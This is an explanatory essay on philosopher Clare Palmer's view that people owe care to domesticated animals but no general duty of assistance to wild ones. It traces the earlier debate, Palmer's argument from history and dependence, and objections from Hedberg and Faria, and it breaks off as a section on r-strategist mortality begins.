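# Clare Palmer's laissez-faire intuition about wild animals

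## The question before 2010: if animal suffering matters, must we help wild animals?

The laissez-faire intuition is the belief that we should care for and assist domesticated animals but leave wild animals alone. The name comes from Clare Palmer, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, who examined the belief in her book *Animal Ethics in Context* (2010) and defended one form of it. Most people who hold it have probably never put it into words. It conflicts with another common belief among people who think animals matter morally, which is that animals with the same capacities should receive the same treatment. Philosophers had argued over parts of this conflict for decades before Palmer wrote about it.

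Palmer's book *Animal Ethics in Context* opens with two news stories. In September 2007 a herd of wildebeest, large antelopes that migrate each year between Tanzania and Kenya, surged into Kenya's Mara River. They could not climb the steep bank on the far side, and thousands drowned. Wadhams (2007) reported for National Geographic News that conservation workers who counted the carcasses put the toll at 10,000. The Kenya Wildlife Service counted 5,000, about 2,000 more than in an ordinary year. Tourists watched and took photographs. In an interview about the book, Palmer (2011) observed that nobody argued the tourists should have stepped in or spoke of "animal neglect".

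The second story comes from England. In January 2008 inspectors visited Spindle Farm, near Amersham in Buckinghamshire, and found more than 100 horses, ponies and donkeys alongside the bodies of 32 others. Witnesses told the court of animals with little food, crammed into pens ankle-deep in their own faeces, according to The Independent's *Family convicted for neglecting horses* (2009). The court found five members of one family guilty of failing to meet the welfare needs of 114 horses, which is an offence of omission. It also found two of them guilty of causing unnecessary suffering to 40 horses. The public was disgusted and blamed the family.

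The river case is a little more complicated than it sounds. Kenyan officials suggested that tourist vehicles had crowded the herd away from its usual crossing and that deforestation upstream had raised the water, though a conservation worker who saw the drownings flatly denied that tourists were involved. Even so, the officials were complaining that the tourists had helped to cause the deaths, not that they had failed to prevent any. The Mail & Guardian's *Kenya wildebeest toll 'exaggerated by tourists'* (2007) also reports one official as saying that nobody could have done anything. If that were true, it would be enough to explain why nobody blamed the onlookers. But reserve managers did try to stop wildebeest from crossing at certain deep points, and the Sheldrick Wildlife Trust's *Mara Mobile Veterinary Unit* (2007) includes a vet's opinion that this had reduced the deaths. The same vet's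 team was treating injured buffaloes, lions and zebras in the area that month. So people do sometimes help wild animals, and sometimes it works, but nobody seems to have believed that the tourists owed the wildebeest any help.

### Like capacities, like treatment

A being is morally considerable if its interests count in their own right. Someone who objects to kicking a dog only because it will upset the owner treats the owner as morally considerable and the dog as property. According to the lecture notes *Clare Palmer, Animal Ethics in Context*, Palmer separates moral considerability from the questions of how much a being counts against others and whether it has rights. She holds that mammals and birds are morally considerable because they can feel pain, fear and frustration, so their lives can go better or worse for them. She does not claim that they are self-aware, and she sets fish and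 reptiles aside because the evidence about them is less certain.

The two cases involve no such uncertainty. Wildebeest and horses are both big grazing mammals, and there is no reason to think that a wildebeest suffers less from drowning than a horse does from thirst.

Hedberg, in *Animals, Relations, and the Laissez-Faire Intuition*, calls theories "capacity-oriented" if they base what we owe an animal on its capacities. Most leading theories in animal ethics are of this kind, and much of their force comes from an argument about consistency. If an animal has the capacities that make a human being's interests matter, then discounting the animal's interests because of its species, which philosophers call speciesism, is arbitrary, much as it is arbitrary to discount a person's interests because of race. The same argument applies when we compare one animal with another. Palmer cites a UK Vegetarian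 Society campaign that asked why people make pets of some animals and mincemeat of others, and she finds the underlying thought hard to resist.

Applied to wild animals, though, the thought seems to imply duties that few campaigners intended. A house cat and a Scottish wildcat have much the same capacities. If we owe our dogs veterinary care because they can suffer, then, as Palmer points out, we appear to owe it to wolves too. And a drowning wildebeest would have the same claim as a starving horse on anyone able to help it. Anyone who denies this has to find something besides an animal's capacities that affects what we owe it.

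On Palmer's account, people who share the laissez-faire intuition believe that "we just do not have duties to assist wild animals", a line Hedberg quotes from her book. People could also deny that we must help by holding that helping always does more harm than good, or that some more urgent duty always outweighs it. Palmer rejects both claims as accounts of the intuition because each assumes that there is a duty to help.

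The difference between harming and failing to assist is a more promising basis for the laissez-faire intuition. Palmer defines harming an animal as making it worse off than it would have been had one not acted, and assisting it as making it better off than it would have been. Only a moral agent, a being who can answer for its actions, can do either, so a tree that falls on a deer does not harm it in this sense. A vet who hurts a dog in the course of curing it does not harm it either, because harm depends on the animal's interests over time.

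By these definitions, a tourist who watches a wildebeest drown has not harmed it, because the animal is no worse off than if the tourist had stayed at home. A driver who causes the drowning by blocking the safe crossing with a minibus has harmed it. Palmer (2015), in *Against the View That We Are Normally Required to Assist Wild Animals*, follows the philosopher Frances Kamm in saying that harm imposes on the victim, while a demand to assist imposes on the helper.

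Most people think that harming is worse than not helping, but very few think not helping is always acceptable, and the older debate starts from that second point.

### A duty to relieve suffering, whatever its cause

By November 1971, poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had left at least nine million refugees destitute in East Bengal, and rich countries were sending a fraction of the aid needed. Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence and Morality* (1972) used this case to argue for the general principle that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. In Singer's well-known example, a man walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning and ought to wade in, even though his clothes will get muddy.

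Singer argued that neither distance nor the presence of other bystanders makes a moral difference, so a refugee ten thousand miles away has the same claim to our help as a child drowning in a nearby pond. If he is right, giving to famine relief is a duty, and people who spend the money on fashionable clothes instead are doing wrong.

Singer's principle applies whatever the cause of the suffering. He saw Bengal as only the latest in a series of emergencies, some natural and some man-made. The principle is not restricted to human beings either, and later in the 1970s Singer argued that equality extends to animals, because any being that can suffer has interests, and like interests deserve equal consideration. Palmer combines the two positions. Suffering is bad, and we ought to prevent it when we can do so without a comparable sacrifice. An animal's suffering counts as much as the like suffering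 of a person. So we ought to spare a wildebeest from suffering if we can do so without a comparable sacrifice, even when a river is the only cause.

In a 1973 exchange of letters in the *New York Review of Books*, Singer himself advised leaving wildlife alone, because people know too little about ecosystems to be confident that interfering would reduce suffering. This advice may well have been sound, but it depends on a prediction about the effects of intervening. Palmer calls arguments of this type contingent. They no longer apply where we can reasonably expect an intervention to work, as we might with a vaccine against a very painful disease.

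Long before Singer, critics tried to embarrass defenders of animals by pointing to how animals treat each other. The Scottish philosopher D. G. Ritchie, who died in 1903, asked whether believers in animal rights would have to defend the mouse against the cat. In *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, Mark Sagoff (1984) quoted Ritchie and developed the taunt into a more careful argument against the hope, common at the time, that concern for animals could provide a foundation for environmentalism.

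Sagoff distinguished the claim that people should not be cruel to animals from the claim that they should prevent and relieve animal suffering however it arises. He accepted the first as a platitude and found only the second philosophically interesting. He argued that anyone who holds the second must want society to relieve suffering "whether in the chicken coop or in the wild". He added that most of the suffering occurs in the wild, since most young animals there die soon after birth.

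Sagoff described what a society that accepted this duty might do. It could put out surplus grain laced with contraceptives, so that fewer animals were born only to die early. It could convert the national parks into farms, adopt starving deer as pets and heat animals' dens in winter. For birds that now eat earthworms, it could stock birdhouses with soy protein made to look and smell like worms.

Sagoff said he did not care whether readers took this as an ideal or as a *reductio*, an argument that refutes a position by drawing out its absurd consequences. He argued that the two movements had to read it differently. Environmentalists will sacrifice individual animals to preserve the integrity of ecosystems, while animal liberationists, if they are serious about reducing misery, must be willing in principle to sacrifice the ecosystem for the animals. He concluded that nobody could be both an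 environmentalist and an animal liberationist.

Singer's 1973 advice is only a partial defence. It explains why a liberationist might oppose heated dens in practice. But someone who leaves the wildebeest alone only because a rescue would backfire concedes that we would owe it a rescue that worked, which is enough for Sagoff's argument.

### Rights against harm

Sagoff thought that an appeal to rights would lead to the same conclusion. He borrowed the philosopher Henry Shue's idea that people have basic rights to physical security and subsistence, and that these oblige society to provide both, not just to avoid taking them away. If animals have rights in the same sense, society must feed the hungry ones.

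Tom Regan had published *The Case for Animal Rights* the year before, and his theory gives animals rights of a narrower sort. Regan (2004) summarised it in a new preface to the book. Some animals are what he called subjects-of-a-life. They perceive, want, remember and anticipate, and what happens to them matters to them. Every such individual has equal inherent value, which belongs to the individual and does not vary with how happy or useful that individual is. From this Regan derived a right to respectful treatment, which forbids anyone to treat a subject-of-a-life as a resource, and no total of benefits to others can justify harming one intentionally. He drew the line cautiously at mentally normal mammals aged a year or more, but allowed that other animals might qualify.

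Adult wildebeest and adult horses are both above that line, so Regan's theory, which is as capacity-oriented as Singer's, gives them identical rights. It avoids Sagoff's conclusion because these rights are negative, meaning that they protect an animal against what moral agents might do to it, such as killing it or using it for their own ends. As Palmer reads him, Regan did not defend any right to food, medical care or rescue. Wolves and rivers cannot violate rights, so Regan denied that we have a duty to defend prey against predators.

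Regan did accept one duty to help. Abbate (2016), in *How to Help when It Hurts*, points to his statement that we should assist those who are "victims of injustice at the hands of others". This fits the two cases that open Palmer's book rather well. The horses at Spindle Farm were victims of the people who kept them, so outsiders had a duty to step in. There was no such duty to help the wildebeest, because nobody had wronged them, at least if the tourists kept their distance.

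Palmer grants that a theory based only on negative rights can take animals seriously without requiring anyone to intervene in the wild. She is dissatisfied with it because of what it implies about humans. If our only duties are to respect negative rights and to protect them from violation, then a passer-by who leaves a child to drown after she slips into a shallow pond has done nothing wrong, since the child is not the victim of any injustice. Hardly anyone can accept that, so Palmer argues that the theory is incomplete.

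Dale Jamieson had made much the same objection in 1990. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a man who has not seen it. On Regan's account, we have a duty of justice to warn him if a person set it moving, but not if a wolf or a landslide did. Regan replied that he had written only about justice, that his theory allowed for a further duty of beneficence, and that he should have said more about it. Such a duty would explain why we should warn the man, but if it covers anyone in need, it might well require us to help the wildebeest too. Regan answered that wild animals, unlike small children, can survive by their own abilities, and that we respect them by letting them do so. This has some appeal as a general policy, but it does little for an animal that cannot get up the bank without help.

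Palmer was looking for a theory on which animals matter morally and we have some duties to help others, such as a drowning child, but those duties do not extend to wild animals. She proposed that a duty to help an individual can depend on our history and relationship with them as well as on their capacities.

Palmer came to the subject from environmental ethics, the topic of her earlier books. She took her doctorate at Oxford in 1993, held posts in Britain, Australia and the United States, and has served as president of the International Society for Environmental Ethics. She wrote *Animal Ethics in Context* partly to reconcile animal ethics with environmental ethics, after Sagoff had declared the split between them final. If we owe nothing to individual wolves in the wild, a person can care about both dogs and wild ecosystems without contradiction. She also thought that animal ethics had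 focused too much on when people may harm animals and had neglected when they should help them. She wanted the book to help people make decisions about particular animals, especially the unowned animals that live alongside people in what she calls the contact zone, such as urban scavengers and animals displaced by spreading suburbs.

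## Palmer's argument in 2010 and her restatements

Leaving wild animals alone could mean never interfering with them, or only that nobody has to help them. In her book, Palmer separates three versions of the laissez-faire intuition, which Hedberg sets out from her text. All three include a duty not to harm wild animals, but they differ over helping them. Palmer describes the duty not to harm as prima facie, meaning that a weightier consideration can override it.

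On the strong version, we should neither harm nor assist wild animals, so a hiker who digs a deer out of a snowdrift does something wrong. On the weak version, the hiker may dig the deer out but does not have to, whatever people have done to the deer before. Palmer defends the no-contact version, which agrees with the weak version about a deer that has had nothing to do with people. But if our contact with an animal has affected it badly and in more than a trivial way, we may have a duty to help it. For example, if a road crew had driven the deer into the drift, someone might well have a duty to dig it out.

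Palmer rejects the strong version of the laissez-faire intuition, which forbids helping wild animals. In 2015 she stated outright that assisting them is not required but may be permissible. The term "laissez-faire" can easily suggest a ban, as can the abstract of Palmer (2010), which describes the fate of animals living independently in the wild as "not any of our moral business".

The book goes slightly further. Suppose a walker finds a squirrel dying slowly after a predator's attack and could end its pain with little effort. Hettinger (2018) reports in *Naturalness, Wild-Animal Suffering, and Palmer on Laissez-Faire* that Palmer thinks the walker could pass by without doing wrong, but that she calls helping "perhaps desirable" because ignoring the squirrel might show an insensitive character. This is an odd reason because it concerns the walker, whereas most people who stopped to help would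 do so because the squirrel was in pain.

### Defences that Palmer rejects

Other writers had already given reasons for leaving wild animals alone, and Palmer rejected most of them. The most familiar is that intervention does more harm than good. Singer's advice of 1973 rested on our ignorance of ecosystems, and in 2001 the philosopher Jennifer Everett appealed to the long-term benefits of leaving evolution undisturbed. Palmer answers that helping sometimes works. The lecture notes *Palmer, Chap 5* contrast two cases. If people feed a hungry bear, it gets used to human food, which ends in disaster for the bear. But if they vaccinate mountain sheep against a disease that kills 75% of them, each sheep is better off over time. Someone who objects to helping only because it backfires therefore has no reason to leave the sheep unvaccinated.

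Palmer later added examples, such as contraceptives for fast-growing populations and mercy killing for animals that would otherwise soon die painfully. She thought such measures would pass the test even after considering other uses of the same resources. She also expected ignorance to become a weaker excuse for not intervening as technology improves, at least for small-scale interventions.

A consequentialist, who judges actions by their results, might still propose a general rule against interfering, on the grounds that people are bad at judging individual cases. Palmer replies that a blanket rule is empirically implausible. A consequentialist would need many specific rules, and rules that allowed some vaccinations would no longer amount to leaving wild animals alone.

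Palmer also has a deeper objection, which Hedberg thinks is the better one. In consequentialist reasoning, the source of an animal's pain makes no difference to what we should do about it. Most of us think it does, because people who cause a bad situation have a special responsibility to fix it.

Everett also argued that help could be bad for wild animals. If people regularly assisted wild deer, Everett wrote, "it is questionable whether they could flourish according to their natures". A dog, by contrast, can receive care all its life and still flourish as a dog. According to *Palmer, Chap 5*, Palmer replies that this might make sense for deer as a species but not for an individual deer about to starve.

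A mountaineer can prefer a dangerous life to a long one and resent anyone who interferes. Palmer doubts that a deer can have such a sophisticated preference, and its behaviour suggests that it doesn't want to be left alone. A starving deer will typically take food, and a hunted one will take a chance to escape if somebody provides it. Deer do resist medical treatment, but that hardly shows that they would rather stay ill.

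Palmer finds it strange to think of wildness, or being left alone by people, as an ability like running that is good for a deer whether or not the deer wants it. A young animal may need a relationship with its parents to flourish, but this view claims that an animal needs to have no relationship with people, which is especially hard to believe when the animal will die without help. She also considers a comparison with wise parents who let their grown-up children run their own lives. The comparison does not support leaving a starving deer to die, because even those parents step in when a child's life is in danger.

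Another defence holds that nature is valuable because people have not shaped it, and that this value outweighs whatever an animal would gain from being rescued. If the argument worked, it would support the strong version, since rescuing an animal would damage something more important. Palmer thinks it would be hard to show that the wildness of a place matters more than the lives of the animals we could save there. This is her least developed rejection, and Hedberg observes that she expresses scepticism without arguing the point at length. Hettinger has since defended leaving nature alone on these grounds. He would still allow someone to shoot a dying elk, because a single act of mercy reduces naturalness only slightly, but he opposes large programmes such as eliminating predators.

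Palmer wants to show that we have no duty to relieve suffering throughout the wild. Relieving it would be an enormous task, and some people would see it as another attempt to shape the whole world to human preferences. She takes both worries seriously but does not base her view on them.

### From harm to history

Palmer's argument begins with the duty not to harm, which depends only on an animal's capacities. This duty covers every animal that can suffer, regardless of who owns it or where it lives.

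A consequentialist will ask why causing pain is worse than allowing the same amount when we could stop it by pressing a button. Palmer answers that outcomes are not the only thing that matters. In a passage that Hettinger quotes, she writes that "one is peculiarly responsible for what one does" and not responsible in the same way for what one could have prevented. According to the lecture notes *Palmer, Chap 4*, she also objects that if we were just as responsible for everything we fail to prevent, our responsibilities would expand hugely.

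This explains why harming is worse than not helping, but it doesn't explain when we have to help. Palmer draws on the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick to answer that question. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick contrasted principles on which the justice of a distribution depends only on who has what at a given moment with historical principles, on which it depends on how the distribution came about. To show that history matters, he imagined ten Robinson Crusoes who have each worked alone for two years on separate islands. They discover one another by radio, learn that some have much more than others, and find that they could transfer goods between islands.

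Nozick denied that the Crusoe with the least has any claim of justice on the others, even if his island was the poorest or he was the least able to look after himself. Part of the reason is that each man is entitled to what he has produced. The other part, as Hedberg points out, is that none of them is responsible for anyone else's situation. Palmer needs this second part because deer have no property to compare with ours.

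She takes a similar case from Thomas Pogge, a philosopher who writes about global poverty. Suppose we discovered people on Venus who were very badly off and could help them with little sacrifice. Pogge held that doing nothing would not violate a duty of justice, because we would not be contributing to their misery. He thinks poor people on Earth are in a different position because affluent people have shaped shared institutions to their own advantage, shut the poor out of natural resources without compensation, and inherited the benefits of a violent common history. Pogge can therefore defend large duties to the distant poor while accepting the libertarian idea that harming people is very different from failing to help them.

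Some bad things are unjust and others are merely bad. Unequal access to health care can be unjust, but rain on a picnic and a baby's being born with a cleft palate are not. Palmer applies this distinction to animals, and the hunger of a deer in a remote forest is bad but not unjust. In the book's words, which Hedberg quotes, a wild animal's situation "reflects no injustice, and no moral agents were involved in bringing it about". Palmer concludes that we have no duty to assist the animal.

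Palmer relies on the causal and institutional distance between us and wild animals. A deer is distant in this sense when it lives independently of us and we have had no part in its troubles. Physical distance does not matter, since it would be unreasonable to give an animal's suffering less weight because the animal is farther away. Emotional distance would fit the intuition quite well, because people love their dogs and rarely know a wild animal as an individual, but according to the lecture notes *Palmer, Ch 3*, she chose not to base her theory on emotional closeness.

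The Crusoe and Venusian cases do not quite establish this conclusion, because both concern justice, and Pogge explicitly says that ignoring the Venusians would violate a duty of beneficence. To move from "no injustice" to "no duty", Palmer needs the further premise that duties to assist arise only from agreements or special relations, including those created by past harm. *Palmer, Chap 5* labels this her "libertarian move", and much of the later dispute is about whether to accept it. Palmer holds that we still owe human strangers some help, because all human beings are related closely enough to have such duties to each other.

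Palmer's argument does not require readers to share the laissez-faire intuition already, since she warns in the book that intuitions can mislead us about how to act, and she confirmed to Hedberg that her starting point is effectively the literature on past-dependent claims. Some reviewers thought that she assumed the intuition and built a theory to fit it. The book's layout encourages this reading, because it opens with the wildebeest and the horses and gives only about six pages to the argument from history.

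### Dependence that people create

If duties to assist come from a history of human involvement, domesticated animals have a great deal of that history. Palmer defines domestication as deliberate human control over breeding. A grey squirrel that lives happily in a city park is not domesticated in this sense, nor is a zoo animal whose breeding nobody deliberately controls.

She distinguishes two ways in which people make animals dependent. An animal is externally dependent if it could look after itself but people have prevented it from doing so. A captured wolf in an enclosure cannot hunt, so the people who shut it in have to feed it. An animal is internally dependent if breeding has left it unable to manage alone. Examples in *Palmer, Chap 5* include cows that can give birth only by caesarean section and laboratory mice bred to develop cancer. Domesticated horses are a less extreme case.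 When released into the wild, many fail to grow a thick enough winter coat, and wild horses often attack them.

Palmer compares breeding such an animal with having a child. Other people's children are as vulnerable as our own and have much the same capacities, so neither vulnerability nor capacities can explain why parents owe special care to their own. Parents owe it because they brought this particular child into the world in a state of need. A parent who then refuses to care for the child does something much worse than a stranger who refuses. Palmer argues that people take on a similar obligation when they deliberately create an animal that will need them, and in two respects the case for animals looks stronger. Domesticated animals stay dependent for life, whereas children usually grow out of it. Breeders also influence the animal's body and temperament, which deepens their responsibility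 for how its life goes.

The comparison is weaker when we ask who has the obligation. A child has two parents, but domestication is the work of many people over a long time. Someone who buys a puppy clearly takes on its care, while most of us never agreed to look after dairy cows. Palmer therefore needs some form of group responsibility. She draws on Pogge's point about shared institutions and on the philosopher Virginia Held, who argues that people can be partly responsible for harm to a group if they share the attitudes that make it vulnerable, even if they did not directly cause the harm.

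Hettinger applies Palmer's demanding account to a squirrel hit by a car. It implies that a passer-by has a duty to help the squirrel, even if someone else was driving, because the passer-by benefits from cars and shares the attitudes that make such injuries acceptable. The passer-by would have no such duty to a squirrel with identical injuries from a hawk.

### One hungry animal, four histories

The injured squirrel belongs to the contact zone, which lies between the fully wild and the fully domesticated. Palmer calls an animal fully wild if it is not domesticated and lives in a place where people have had relatively little effect. Many of the animals we encounter most often meet only one of these conditions or neither. An escaped parakeet is not domesticated but lives in town, and a feral cat descends from animals that people bred but is no longer under anyone's control. Palmer has said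 that such animals "often fall below the radar" of people who want to protect the wild and of people who argue about farms and laboratories.

An animal does not have a claim to our help just because it lives in the contact zone. The no-contact version refers only to contact that affects animals badly, so it gives us no duty to feed a fox that does well on our scraps.

Suppose four animals are equally hungry in a hard winter and equally able to suffer. On a capacity-oriented view, they have the same claim to food, although some might be harder to reach than others. On Palmer's contextual view, their claims differ because they have different histories.

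A deer in a remote forest is hungry because the winter is hard. According to the laissez-faire intuition, people should not make its situation worse, and they may feed it, but they do nothing wrong by leaving it to starve. Anyone who decides to feed it should consider the bear and check that the food will help.

Another deer is hungry because builders have put a housing estate on its winter feeding ground. Palmer counts habitat destruction among the things that can create a duty to assist, so this deer probably has a claim to help, though it is less clear who owes it. The developer is the obvious candidate, but by the reasoning about cars, the council that approved the estate and the residents who live in it would also share some responsibility. The claim also depends on the builders having harmed the deer, which they have not done if it would have gone just as hungry this winter anyway.

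The third animal is a feral cat descended from a pet abandoned several generations ago. Palmer raises almost the same case in 2015, with a diseased cat instead of a hungry one, and asks who is responsible for helping it. The person who abandoned its ancestor may be dead or impossible to trace. Human breeding still partly shaped the cat's body and temperament, which suggests that people collectively owe it something, but Palmer concedes that this may depend on a disputed account of collective responsibility. She leaves the question open, so her theory gives the cat a plausible claim to help but doesn't identify who must provide it.

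The farm horse is the easy case. Its owner has a strong duty to feed it because the owner keeps it in a field where it cannot find enough food, and because people bred its ancestors to live under human care. If the owner fails, other people have good grounds to step in, as they did at Spindle Farm, but the owner's failure is the more serious wrong.

### The later papers

Palmer has restated the argument several times since 2010. In *The moral relevance of the distinction between domesticated and wild animals* (Palmer, 2011), she again based duties of care on the vulnerability that people create, and included animals in zoos and laboratories as well as on farms.

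Two years later, Palmer was more cautious. In *What (If Anything) Do We Owe Wild Animals?* (2013), she described the advantages and difficulties of two views, one based entirely on capacities and one that also considers context and history, without choosing between them. She did insist that "wildness is not a capacity", a claim that MacClellan (2013) disputed in *What the Wild Things Are*. In a passage that Faria (2015) quotes in *Disentangling Obligations of Assistance*, Palmer also mentioned an alternative to her own position, that we might have duties to assist even without prior entanglement, only "much weaker" ones. She wrote that she had no space to develop the idea. The omission is significant because a weak duty to help every wild animal would be incompatible with the no-contact version.

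In 2015 Palmer again defended the contextual view and did not take up the weaker duty. She defined a truly wild animal as one that people have not selectively bred, trapped, confined or restrained, and that lives relatively independently of human contact. She suggested that we might think of such animals as living in something like "sovereign" communities. She acknowledged that climate change and other human influences make it harder to say which animals still fit this definition. She borrowed from the philosopher Joel Feinberg in describing harm as wrongfully setting back someone's significant interests, and she still held that harm leaves the victim worse off.

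In the same paper, Palmer makes a stronger claim than the no-contact version requires. She writes that "we have no reason to try to reduce overall suffering in nature" by reshaping it, even if we could do so successfully, and she regards this as a helpful implication of her view. Having no reason to do something is much stronger than having no duty to do it, since someone may have an excellent reason to give a kidney to a stranger without being obliged to. Hettinger finds it counterintuitive that the suffering of wild animals should give us no direct reason to help them. The claim also fits poorly with Palmer's earlier remark that helping the squirrel would perhaps be desirable. She may have meant only that we have no reason to manage nature as a whole to reduce total suffering. That would be easier to accept, and it would leave room for a reason to help a particular animal.

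In *Should We Offer Assistance to Both Wild and Domesticated Animals?* (2018), Palmer emphasized vulnerability and dependence. She argued that we should normally help domesticated animals when they suffer, but that we have no general obligation to help wild ones because we are not responsible for their vulnerability. She gave habitat destruction and captivity as examples of how people can become responsible for it. She ended the paper by asking whether we should reduce predation if we could do so successfully. MacClellan had already pointed out that her view might permit people to eliminate predators, though it would not oblige them to. In 2019 Palmer restated her position in a chapter of the *Routledge Handbook of Animal Ethics* subtitled "why we're not normally required to assist wild animals".

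## Objections from 2013 on: no duty, or a weak one?

If nobody owes help to a drowning wildebeest, it is hard to see why a passer-by owes help to a drowning child he has never met. On Palmer's account, duties to assist come only from agreements and special relations, and the passer-by has no agreement with the child and did not push her into the pond. The lecture notes *Palmer, Ch 7* point out the odd result that we would probably owe help to a child starving in a distant country, because we are likely to benefit from some injustice that keeps her poor, but not to a child drowning in front of us who fell in by accident. The notes also describe a lifeboat with room for either a human stranger or a dog. Even committed defenders of animal rights think the human comes first, but Palmer's theory seems to favour the dog, since people bred it to depend on them.

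Palmer replies that human beings are never complete strangers to one another. In the book she draws on Leslie Pickering Francis and Richard Norman, who argued in 1978 that a rich network of relations connects people, who communicate, justify themselves to one another, trade, cooperate, run political institutions together and belong to families. As members of this community, people owe each other some help, at least when the threat is serious and helping is easy. In 2015 Palmer gave a version closer to Pogge's work on poverty, in which social and structural connections between "virtually all people" benefit some and cause suffering to others. Both versions rely on relations that a deer in a remote forest does not have with people.

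The reply does not depend on species as such, since a dog that lives in a family and communicates with its owners is also partly inside the network. But the reply relies heavily on the network to explain why we must rescue any human being at all.

Hedberg doubts that it can. We share no institutions with Pogge's Venusians, yet surely we would owe them some help if they were desperate and we could help with little sacrifice. He also points out that a global human community is a recent development, yet a passer-by many centuries ago still had a duty to rescue a drowning child. Palmer could answer that the child and her neighbours shared a village, which was enough of a community to give them that duty. That answer would not cover a traveller from a distant country walking past the pond.

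Palmer might appeal instead to the ability of human beings to justify themselves to each other, which the traveller had long before there was a world economy. But this ability is a capacity, so if it is enough to create the duty, Palmer is no longer explaining the duty by a relation, and the Venusians probably qualify too.

Hedberg's other main objection is that shared membership of a community is the wrong reason for the rescue. The passer-by should rescue the child because she will otherwise die, and the child's membership of a worldwide network seems irrelevant. Palmer has a partial answer. A father feeds his daughter because she is hungry, but their relationship helps explain why he in particular has to do it. But anyone who comes across the pond has to rescue the child, so there is no special responsibility for a relationship to explain.

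Faria asks how connections between people could create duties. One possibility is that these connections cause the suffering. This may be true of much poverty, but people also suffer from diseases, earthquakes and droughts that nobody caused. Another possibility is that duties depend on taking part in the network. Then we would owe nothing to humans who cannot communicate, trade or cooperate, for example because of a severe disability. Most of these people have families, and family membership is on Palmer's list, so she excludes fewer of them than Faria suggests. Still, an abandoned baby with such a disability ought to have as good a claim to rescue as any other baby.

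Faria also considers a reading on which the network leaves some people worse off than others, and equality gives us a reason to help them whatever caused their trouble. She argues that if equality matters in this way, it matters for every being whose life can go well or badly. Wild animals are among the worst off, so on this reading Palmer's reply would give us a duty to help them.

Palmer admits that her account of the human community is open to dispute, but maintains that her general approach "does not stand or fall by these arguments" (quoted in Jalagania 2021, *The Ethics of Wild Animal Suffering*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Mannheim). Jalagania thinks Palmer underestimates the problem, because a theory that cannot explain why we must save the child is at best incomplete. Palmer can hardly reject this standard, since she used the same case to show that Regan's theory was incomplete.

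### A weak duty to every wild animal

Hedberg solves this by giving up the claim that we have no duty. On his Gradient View, we have a weak duty to assist every wild animal, which typically applies only when the animal's need is great and the burden on us is minimal. The duty becomes stronger if our contact with the animal has affected it badly. Other considerations can outweigh the duty, and help that really benefits the animal is always permissible.

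He argues that Palmer's own premises lead to this view. Her examples show that we owe more to those with whom we have special relations than to others, but not how much we owe to the others. We might have strong duties to wild animals and even stronger ones to domesticated animals, or weak duties to wild animals, or none. Palmer needs a reason for choosing the last of these, and the analogy with Pogge supports weak duties, because Pogge thinks that ignoring the Venusians would violate a duty of beneficence.

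Hedberg keeps Palmer's idea that history matters. He rejects a Moderate View, on which we have the same weak duty to all wild animals and nothing more, because it treats an animal we have harmed like one we have never affected.

Faria makes a similar point about Palmer's comparison with parents. Parents may well owe more to their own children than to other people's, but it doesn't follow that they owe other children nothing. Most people would think it wrong to let a child they could help die of malaria just because they hadn't exposed her to it. Faria argues that accepting the weaker duty Palmer mentioned in 2013 would amount to a completely different view from Palmer's own, and that Palmer's arguments best support this different view.

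In practice the change might be fairly small. Hedberg accepts Palmer's duty not to harm wild animals, which already rules out some ways of helping them. *Palmer, Ch 8*, another set of lecture notes, gives the example of a disease that will wipe out a herd of elk unless people kill some of them to create a buffer zone. If the disease has a natural origin, Palmer's view forbids the cull, because it would harm some elk to help others. It also forbids saving blue tits from a magpie in a way that harms the magpie. A weak duty to assist would probably not change either verdict, so accepting the Gradient View does not commit anyone to policing predators.

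The two views do disagree about the dying squirrel. Palmer would let the walker pass it by, even though she thinks a person of good character would stop. Hedberg objects that a virtuous person who cared about the integrity of ecosystems might instead let the squirrel writhe, so that its noise would attract a scavenger. He concludes that if we are sure the walker ought to help, we should accept that there is a duty to do so.

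The appeal to compassion has another difficulty. If a compassionate person would help the squirrel on the path, she should presumably care just as much about a squirrel in the next valley, which would give her reason to relieve suffering throughout the wild. *Palmer, Ch 8* gives a reply from the philosopher Ron Sandler, who thinks that compassion for animals need not involve seeking out opportunities to help. It may be a disposition to help when a suitable opportunity comes up, such as a dolphin stranded on a nearby beach. This seems reasonable as an account of a virtue, but it does not answer Hedberg's question of why the walker must help when she has the opportunity.

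The squirrel example will mainly persuade people who already think that walking past is wrong. Someone who thinks walking past is merely callous can agree with Palmer. The drowning child example is a more serious problem for her because she accepts that the passer-by has a duty and must explain where that duty comes from.

### Faria's three buttons

Faria's best-known case against Palmer sets aside the burden of helping. Suppose you can press button A, button B, or neither. Button A makes all human beings immune to every lethal form of cancer. Button B does the same only for those with whom you are entangled in a morally relevant way. The two buttons are equally burdensome to press. According to Faria, Palmer's view requires you to press B but permits you not to press A, since B satisfies all your special obligations. Most people would find it very odd to choose B.

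But if Palmer is right that social and structural connections link virtually all people, B protects nearly everyone A protects. The only exceptions are people without such connections, perhaps the members of a completely isolated tribe. So the case doesn't show that Palmer would let us neglect strangers in general.

It still undermines one of Palmer's reasons for denying a general duty to assist. In her 2015 paper, she says we have no general duties to make others better off "at our own expense". Pressing A requires no more of us than pressing B, so that reason cannot justify leaving the tribe out.

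Suppose instead that button A protects all deer from a painful disease, button B protects only the deer that people have harmed, and both are equally easy to press and have no side effects. Palmer's view would permit us to press B, even though A would help far more individuals, and the appeal to human society doesn't help to justify that choice. Faria extends the argument from the buttons to easy ways of helping wild animals, such as vaccinating a population or rescuing it from a flood, and argues that refusing would show a similar disregard for their interests.

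Faria returned to the argument in her book *Animal Ethics in the Wild*. In the chapter *Relationality* (2022), she objects that Palmer's view does not require us to help distant people in need from natural causes, or to benefit others when we would lose nothing by it. In the book's introduction, *Helping Animals* (2022), she assumes a duty to prevent bad things that is close to Singer's principle. Palmer does not share this assumption but does want to save strangers, so Faria has to rely mainly on the examples about humans to persuade her.

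### How much suffering is at stake

Palmer's opening example of drowning wildebeest may make life in the wild seem better than it is, because most animals die before adulthood. The philosopher Oscar Horta bases his case for intervention on this fact. Biologists traditionally distinguish K-strategists, which have few young and invest heavily in each, from r-strategists, which have very many young and invest little or nothing in their survival. Most animals are r-strategists, including most fish, amphibians and invertebrates.

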